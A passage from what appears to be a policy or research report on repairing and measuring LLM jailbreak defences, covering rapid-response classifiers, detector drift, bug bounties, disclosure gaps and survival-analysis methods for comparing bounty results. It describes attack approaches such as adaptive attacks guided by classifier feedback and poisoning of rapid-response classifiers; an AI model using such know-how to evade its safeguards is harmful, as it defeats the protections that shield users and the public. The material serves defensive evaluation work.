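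The difference between those figures matters if an attacker can keep trying. Suppose an attack originally worked half the time. A 99.6% cut would leave a success rate of 0.2%, and a 93.6% cut would leave 3.2%. Over 20 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success would be about 4% in the first case and 48% in the second.

Much of the improvement came from proliferation. When the researchers retrained the classifier on only the original examples, about 12% of attacks still succeeded, averaged over the familiar and altered versions. With all the generated examples, about 1.3% did. The retrained classifier refused harmless requests only slightly more often than before.

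Even the altered attacks came from families of which the classifier had already been given an example, so the experiment didn't test an entirely new strategy. Peng and colleagues also assumed that the developer would detect successful jailbreaks soon after they happened. They warn that rapid response may be inadequate where a single answer can cause great harm. It is better suited to misuse that takes many exchanges, which gives the developer time to notice and step in.

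Anthropic made rapid response part of its safeguards plan for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. When it announced the model's stricter protections, it said it expected people to discover new jailbreaks and that it would have to keep improving its defences.

### What later studies found

To test how a repair performs over time, Piet and colleagues collected 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless requests from February to December 2023 and trained a detector on the first month's data. Over the next nine months, the share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5%.

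They then retrained a detector every week on its own labels for the latest prompts, with no new human labels. This cut the share of jailbreaks it missed from 4% to 0.3%, while it wrongly flagged one harmless request in 1,000. It did as well as a detector retrained weekly on human labels. In that year, at least, most general-purpose jailbreaks changed slowly enough for a detector to keep up with them.

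If a detector mistakes an entirely new kind of jailbreak for a harmless request, this method trains it to repeat the mistake. Piet and colleagues therefore built a second system, which tests whether a suspicious prompt can get a model to answer other questions it should refuse. This system caught some new attacks that the retrained detector had missed, but made more errors overall. The study did not test attackers who knew about the detector and were trying to evade it.

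*AdaptiveGuard* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) reports a bigger gap between familiar and unfamiliar attacks. LlamaGuard, a widely used classifier, caught 72% of openly harmful prompts but only 12% to 50% across three ways of disguising them. The researchers' own system flags prompts that look unlike its training data and learns from them. It needed a median of two updates to reach its best performance against a new attack, compared with four for LlamaGuard. The researchers counted updates rather than time, so we can't tell how many days a company would need.

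Models that accept pictures as well as text show a similar pattern. *Rethinking Jailbreak Detection of Large Vision Language Models with Representational Contrastive Scoring* (2025) tested two detectors on jailbreaks spread over several messages. Both failed to recognise these attacks without examples, but improved dramatically with only five to ten. Someone still has to catch those first examples before the detectors can learn from them.

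Developers may be able to rely less on examples of known attacks to detect new jailbreaks. *Learning to Detect Unknown Jailbreak Attacks in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) compared a detector adapted on known harmful prompts with one that needed no labelled attacks. The adapted detector did poorly on some unfamiliar kinds of jailbreak, while the one without labelled attacks did well on every kind tested.

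Another approach is to generate new attacks before real attackers find them. *DARWIN* (2026) continuously trains a guard against an automated attacker that also keeps changing. The guard caught an average of 95.0% of unsafe content across nine benchmarks, more than any other guard in the comparison.

Attackers can also target the repair systems themselves. *Rapid Poison* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) showed in experiments that attackers could use the jailbreaks they submitted to make a rapid-response classifier block harmless requests or miss dangerous ones.

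### Can repairs keep up with new attacks?

There may be a limited number of easy attacks, so if each repair blocks a whole family, attackers will have to find harder ones. But new abilities may give attackers new families to exploit faster than developers can collect examples. A model may learn a language that its monitor can't read, for instance, or gain a tool that nobody has attacked before. One of the six strategies that Peng and colleagues tested needs long prompts, so it wasn't practical until models could read them.

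The disagreement is partly about whether developers block attacks faster than new features create them. Suppose, as an invented example, that there are 40 easy families of attack and a developer blocks five a month. If new features create two a month, none will be left in a little over a year, but if they create six, the total will grow by one a month even though every repair works. Nobody has published either rate for a real model.

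Google has said that fixing jailbreaks "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts", which is one reason it doesn't think a disclosure programme is the right solution. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks after a few examples. Both could be right, since a developer may be able to block a known class in days but need years to make a model robust to classes nobody has found. The long-term problem is hard, but that isn't a good reason to leave known jailbreaks unrepaired.

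*JailMeter* (2026) tested published jailbreaks on successive Llama and GPT models and found that they generally worked less often on newer ones, most clearly within the same family. 0DIN found a similar decline when it tested its catalogue of jailbreaks on successive Claude models. However, larger models were sometimes easier to jailbreak than small ones, because the small ones couldn't follow the jailbreaks' complicated instructions. Greater ability can therefore undo some of the benefit of better safety training.

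These results are encouraging, but they can't settle the disagreement, because old jailbreaks could stop working even if attackers were finding new ones just as quickly. A better test would have the same experts attack a model after every round of repairs, with the same access each time, and record the hours they needed to find each new jailbreak. If repairs cover whole families of jailbreaks, the hours should rise. It would also help to know whether each new jailbreak was a variation on one the developer had already repaired or relied on a feature that earlier models lacked.

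The two closest real examples had different results. AISI found OpenAI's biology safeguards harder to jailbreak as the 2025 work went on, but in 2026 it still found cyber jailbreaks of GPT-5.6 Sol in every round of testing. OpenAI has not published the hours for individual rounds in either case. The results suggest repairs are more effective in biology than in cybersecurity.

### What repairs cost and what they miss

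Repairs can lead to more harmless requests being blocked, as the repair to Fable 5 did with coding requests. Piet and colleagues' detector wrongly flagged only 0.1% of harmless requests, but at that rate a service that handled ten million of them a day would still block 10,000.

A developer can limit this by adjusting the classifier's threshold after each update, as Peng and colleagues did, but the classifier may then miss more attacks. Some weaknesses may have no quick repair. Under Anthropic's draft severity scale, assessors can raise a jailbreak's rating if it exploits a fundamental ability of the model that would take a long time to patch.

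Releasing a safer model doesn't repair the older ones that people can still use. For example, many more of 0DIN's techniques worked on Opus 4.8 than on Fable 5, and an attacker doesn't need to jailbreak the newer model if the older one can do the task. A developer could put an updated classifier in front of an old model without retraining it, but would then have to test that combination too, and the classifier might block existing customers' requests that the model used to answer.

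Developers can't repair downloaded copies of open-weight models, which limits how long a repair to a closed model stays useful. In December 2025, the UK AI Security Institute cited outside estimates that open models were four to eight months behind closed ones. If that gap holds, a dangerous ability that a developer blocks in a closed model today could be available in an open model within a year. The institute still sees value in the delay, because it gives governments and companies time to prepare.

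### Why some reports don't lead to repairs

A developer can't repair a jailbreak if the report never reaches the right team. Google directs people to feedback tools in its products, where they can give an answer a thumbs-down and label it unsafe. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried this, received no acknowledgement, and found no way to follow the report or explain the technique. Google also has a form for legal complaints, but warns that submitting it doesn't guarantee action.

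Having contacts at a developer helps to get a jailbreak repaired, but doesn't guarantee it. Gleave's organisation, FAR.AI, tests models for many developers before release. He and Barton-Cooper say that companies listen to its findings but dispute their severity, decide for themselves when to update safeguards and don't promise to act.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave say it is unclear whether the confidentiality agreements for OpenAI's and Anthropic's bounties allow someone who reports a jailbreak to tell other companies whose models it also works on. If they don't, one company could repair its model while its competitors' models remained exposed. The Frontier Model Forum has arranged for its members, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, to share information, but it isn't publicly known how much they use the arrangement.

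Anthropic's programme for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 is more open. Anyone can submit a report without signing a confidentiality agreement. They can also tell other affected companies and publish the findings once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic. But the programme doesn't pay for reports, and it covers only one kind of misuse of one model.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent organisation to receive reports, grade them, alert every affected company and allow a limited time for repairs before researchers publish. Software security has worked much like this since 1988, when the CERT Coordination Center began handling reports of flaws. In July 2026, researchers from several American universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports about AI models to the same centre, but it depends on developers choosing to take part.

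The proposed organisation would also publish how long each company took to repair its models. Companies might then try to look fast by patching only the exact prompt in a report. To discourage that, the organisation could count a repair as complete only after testers had tried new variations on the attack and found that the repair blocked them.

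## Can the numbers be compared from one year to the next?

We can't tell from the published numbers whether finding a new jailbreak takes more work each year, as it should if repairs are improving models' defences. Bounties have produced too few universal jailbreaks to show a change in the rate, and organisers have changed the questions, the testers and the scoring from one test to the next. The most striking sign of progress is a fortyfold rise in the time an expert needed to find a jailbreak, but that figure compares only two systems in one domain.

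### What a constant rate would imply

The simplest way to compare bounties is to assume that universal jailbreaks turn up at a constant average rate of r per participant-hour. The chance of finding none in T participant-hours is then e^(−rT), which falls to 5% when rT is about 3. A bounty that produces none in that time is therefore compatible, at 95% confidence, with any rate up to about 3/T.

The table applies this to four tests of Anthropic's classifiers.

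| Test | Hours | Universal jailbreaks | Rates compatible with the result at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| First bounty, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Over 3,000 | 0 | Up to one per 1,000 hours |
| Public demo, February 2025 | About 3,700 | 1 | One per 660 hours to one per 146,000 |
| Probe and classifier, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1,736 | 0 | Up to one per 580 hours |
| Public cyber bounty, Claude Opus 4.8 | About 1,000 | 0 | Up to one per 333 hours |

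One success is not much more informative than none. The highest rate compatible with the demo's result is about 220 times the lowest. A constant rate of one success per 5,000 hours would easily fit all four results, but the tests covered different models and topics, so this doesn't mean the defences stayed equally strong. They could have become several times stronger or weaker without the change being detectable from these results.

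At the demo's rate of one jailbreak per 3,700 hours, a later bounty of 1,000 hours would find none about 76% of the time. The cyber bounty on Opus 4.8 was about that size, so its clean result isn't evidence that Anthropic's defences had improved since the demo. Even a bounty of 1,736 hours would find none 63% of the time.

If the demo's true rate were exactly one universal jailbreak per 3,700 hours, a later bounty would need about 11,100 hours without one to rule out the same rate at 95% confidence. But that rate is estimated from a single success, which might have been lucky. If the rate stayed the same and the demo and a later bounty of T hours produced one jailbreak between them, the chance that it came from the demo would be 3,700/(3,700 + T). That chance falls to 5% only when the later bounty reaches about 70,000 hours. By the same calculation, if the demo and the first bounty had equal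 rates, the only jailbreak would come from the demo 44% of the time, using Anthropic's mean estimate of 4,720 hours for the bounty.

The rate also depends on what the organiser counts. If Anthropic had counted the hours of everyone who tried the demo, the rate would have been at most one per 10,000 hours. If it had kept the 3,700 hours but accepted the techniques of all four people who passed every level, the rate would have been one per 925 hours. The same week of testing could therefore give rates that differ by more than a factor of ten, before allowing for chance.

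### Where the constant rate breaks down

In a real contest, an hour of one person's work can test a defence far more than an hour of another's. Suppose 300 people each spend ten hours on a bounty, but only five of them have the skill to find a universal jailbreak. The total is 3,000 hours, but only 50 of those hours come from people who could succeed. If nobody does, the organiser can rule out only a success rate above one jailbreak per 17 hours of work by people that skilled. A later bounty with the same total hours but 20 skilled participants would be a much harder test of the defence.

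Participants also learn. All four people who passed every level of the demo did so in its last two days. If each success had been equally likely to come on any of the seven days, the chance of that would be (2/7)^4, or less than 1%. Practice is the obvious explanation, though the prizes Anthropic added partway through may also have made people try harder later in the week.

Each of the four winners needed at least 33 hours. Twenty people working for 50 hours each would therefore probably find more jailbreaks than 1,000 people working for one hour each, although both groups would spend 1,000 hours in total. When participants share what they learn, one discovery can lead to several successes. An organiser who counts those successes as independent will overestimate how often people find new techniques and how precisely the contest has measured that rate.

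Developers' own benchmarks change too. In its system card for GPT-5.6, OpenAI warns that readers generally shouldn't compare its new safety scores with those in earlier cards, because its policies, graders and test questions change over time. It partly solves this by running older models through the current tests, but it uses the latest versions of those models, which may differ from the versions people attacked at launch. OpenAI also describes its results for multi-turn jailbreaks as directional, because it is still changing the test.

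FAR.AI's prices depend on its assumptions about the attacker. Timm and colleagues recalculated the prices for attackers who try each technique on zero to 30 questions before testing it fully. Gemini 3.1 Pro's median price across the five domains ranged from $285 to about $3,300, and Grok 4.5's from $122 to $925. Grok was cheaper to break than Gemini at every setting, so the ranking is dependable. But if a future edition reported a price of $3,000 for Gemini, that would be evidence of better safeguards only if FAR.AI had kept its settings the same.

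### The fortyfold rise in expert effort

The comparison by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) avoids some of these problems because its own experts ran both tests and succeeded each time, taking ten minutes in the first and over seven hours in the second.

However, the fortyfold ratio compares the time it took to reuse a published attack on the first system with the time it took to invent a new one for the second. The rise reflects real progress, because a system that resists every published technique is better defended. But the ratio might have been much smaller if nobody had published a technique that worked on the first system.

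Gaps nearly as large can appear without any time passing. Davies's team found a thirtyfold gap between biology and other topics on a single model. The UK AI Security Institute itself cautions that progress can look rapid or very slight, depending on which systems and kinds of misuse are measured. A different pair of models might have shown no rise, or a fall.

Two data points are too few to project a trend. If the time needed for a jailbreak kept rising fortyfold every six months, an expert who needed ten minutes at the start would need about 270 hours after a year and 10,700 after eighteen months. No later AISI time for biology has turned up to test this. According to The Decoder, the six hours AISI needed for GPT-5.5 were for cyberattacks. Treating that figure as the next point after the seven-hour biology result would be just as misleading. It would suggest that progress had stopped, when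 cyber safeguards were a different and probably less mature defence.

AISI says it didn't write its trends report to compare particular models or to make forecasts. To estimate a rate of progress, it would need to publish jailbreak times for several successive models from the same company, in the same domain.

### Why GPT-5.6 Sol broke in one test and held in another

Tests of the same model can give very different results. AISI broke GPT-5.6 Sol's cyber safeguards in every round of testing before the model's July 2026 launch, but FAR.AI's attacks soon afterwards produced no universal jailbreak. Someone who saw both results on a timeline might think Sol had gone from weak to very strong in a few days.

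The most important difference is probably what the attackers could learn from a failed attempt. A lock with four dials of ten digits has 10,000 combinations, so a thief who learns only whether the lock has opened needs about 5,000 attempts on average, but at most 40 if he hears a click whenever a dial is right. AISI's testers could see classifier results and monitor reasoning, which were less exact than a click but helped them work out which part of an attack to change.

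FAR.AI fixed its attacks in advance, so they couldn't have used such clues. Timm and colleagues say the adaptive methods they left out can be especially effective against the most robust models. Davies and colleagues at AISI had developed one of these methods, Boundary Point Jailbreaking. AISI may have used it or something similar on Sol, but no account found for this report confirms that.

Both tests involved skilled people. FAR.AI's expert put together 500 attacks without tailoring them to any model or domain, whereas AISI's testers could concentrate on Sol's cyber safeguards over several rounds.

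AISI's jailbreaks also had to work throughout long hacking tasks, whereas FAR.AI graded answers to separate questions. The long tasks should have been harder for an attacker, but Sol's safeguards still failed, which suggests that AISI's access and methods gave it a large advantage.

The safeguards had also changed between the tests. By the time FAR.AI tested the public version, OpenAI had worked to fix the jailbreaks that AISI reported, so an attack that worked for AISI might have failed if FAR.AI had tried it.

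FAR.AI's toolkit could also contain many working attacks even though its random search found none. The search could rule out only a success rate above about 0.3%, and 0.3% of more than 100 million possible combinations is at least 300,000.

FAR.AI's result shows that a random or hand-picked selection of ready-made attacks is unlikely to work on Sol. Well-informed experts can still get past its defences, and AISI's result shows that they could do so repeatedly before launch. Both results are useful for judging Sol, but they measure different things, so comparing them doesn't show change over time.

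### How to count the failures

Organisers often report how long successful testers took. This makes a defence look weaker than it is, because it leaves out the time spent by testers who failed. The demo's four winners spent an average of 50 hours each, but participants as a group spent about 925 hours for every person who passed all eight levels.

Survival analysis, a branch of statistics that studies how long events take to happen, can include the testers who failed. Suppose two testers jailbreak a model after five and 20 hours, and three others give up after 40 hours each. The successful testers took 12.5 hours on average. But the five testers spent 145 hours in total and succeeded twice, so if the rate of jailbreaks is constant, the best estimate is one jailbreak per 72.5 hours of testing.

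The method assigns a probability to each tester's result. Let S(t) be the chance that a tester still hasn't succeeded after t hours. A tester who gives up after 40 hours contributes S(40), because we know only that success would have taken longer. This is called right censoring. If the logs show only that a tester succeeded between 4 and 6 hours in, that tester contributes S(4) − S(6), which is called interval censoring. The analyst then finds the rate that makes the whole set of results most likely.

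Security researchers have already used this approach on hacked websites. *Joint Hacking and Latent Hazard Rate Estimation* (2016) handles two gaps in its data that also occur in jailbreak tests. A blacklist may not list a site until some time after it is hacked, and many sites are still unhacked when the study ends. Its model also lets the risk of hacking change over time and vary with each site's characteristics, each of which adds a separate contribution to a baseline risk.

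A similar statistical model of jailbreaks could estimate how much a tester's experience, access to classifier results or a new version of the safeguards changes the jailbreak rate. It would need data on individual testers working under overlapping conditions. If all the experts attacked the new AI model and all the novices attacked the old one, no statistical method could separate the effect of skill from that of the defence.

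A brief search found no published survival analysis of the time people take to find jailbreaks, though one may exist. Anthropic probably has some of the data needed for one, because it estimated the hours spent on its first bounty from individual participants' usage logs. FAR.AI already treats the cost of breaking a model as right-censored when it finds no universal jailbreak, which is why it reports "over $14,200" instead of leaving the entry blank.

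### What a comparable series would need

A useful series would start with a fixed set of tasks, pass mark and grading method. The organiser would have to keep the tasks private so that developers couldn't train on them. When some tasks became outdated, the organiser could run both the old and new sets on the same models for a year to see how much of any change in the results came from the tasks.

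Keeping testers' skill fixed is harder, because good testers improve and get better tools. One solution is to have them also attack an old system whose model and classifiers have been frozen. The following figures are invented.

| | Testers in 2027 | Testers in 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen system from 2026 | 10 hours | 4 hours |
| Newest model that year | 20 hours | 20 hours |
| Newest model compared with frozen system | 2 times as long | 5 times as long |

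The newest model takes 20 hours to jailbreak in both years, but the testers of 2028 are two and a half times faster against the frozen system. This suggests that the 2028 model is about two and a half times harder to jailbreak than its predecessor was. This adjustment assumes that the testers' new tools help equally against both systems. If the tools exploit a weakness that only the old system has, the adjustment will exaggerate the progress.

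Comparing results across years therefore requires retesting old systems with new attacks. 0DIN and *JailMeter* did the reverse, running old attacks on new systems. Some of the people who retest an old, unchanged system should be new to it, because anyone who remembers last year's jailbreak could repeat it in minutes.

All testers in a series should have the same access. An organiser could run one series with ordinary accounts and another in which testers see the classifiers' results. Each report should also include the hours spent by testers who failed.

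The test also has to be difficult enough to break the best models. FAR.AI ran its full set of attacks on two Claude models and two GPT models and found no universal jailbreak for any of them, so it couldn't measure whether the newer ones were stronger. Timm and colleagues write that the safeguards of Fable and Sol are much more robust than those of their predecessors, but they base this on other testing by their team and others in the field. Their comparison of Grok 4.3 with Grok 4.5 is more informative because both models failed often enough to show differences between domains.

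Even a well-designed contest may need to be very large. If two contests of equal length test equally strong defences and produce five universal jailbreaks between them, the chance that all five come from the first is 0.5^5, or about 3%. With four, it is about 6%. So a fall from five to none is the smallest that would count as clear evidence of improvement by the usual 5% standard. At the demo's rate, each contest would need about 18,500 hours to produce five on average. Organisers could learn more from fewer hours by also recording partial successes, such as how many questions each technique answered, provided they paid for these the same way each year.

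FAR.AI plans to revise its standard as attacks improve, which will keep the test relevant. But results from before and after a revision won't be comparable unless FAR.AI also reruns older models under the new rules. For closed models, it can do this only if developers keep both the old model and its original classifiers available to testers. AISI may be better placed to arrange this, because it already works with the leading developers and has studied more than 30 frontier systems. It could publish how long each new model took to jailbreak compared with an older one kept unchanged, without naming either.
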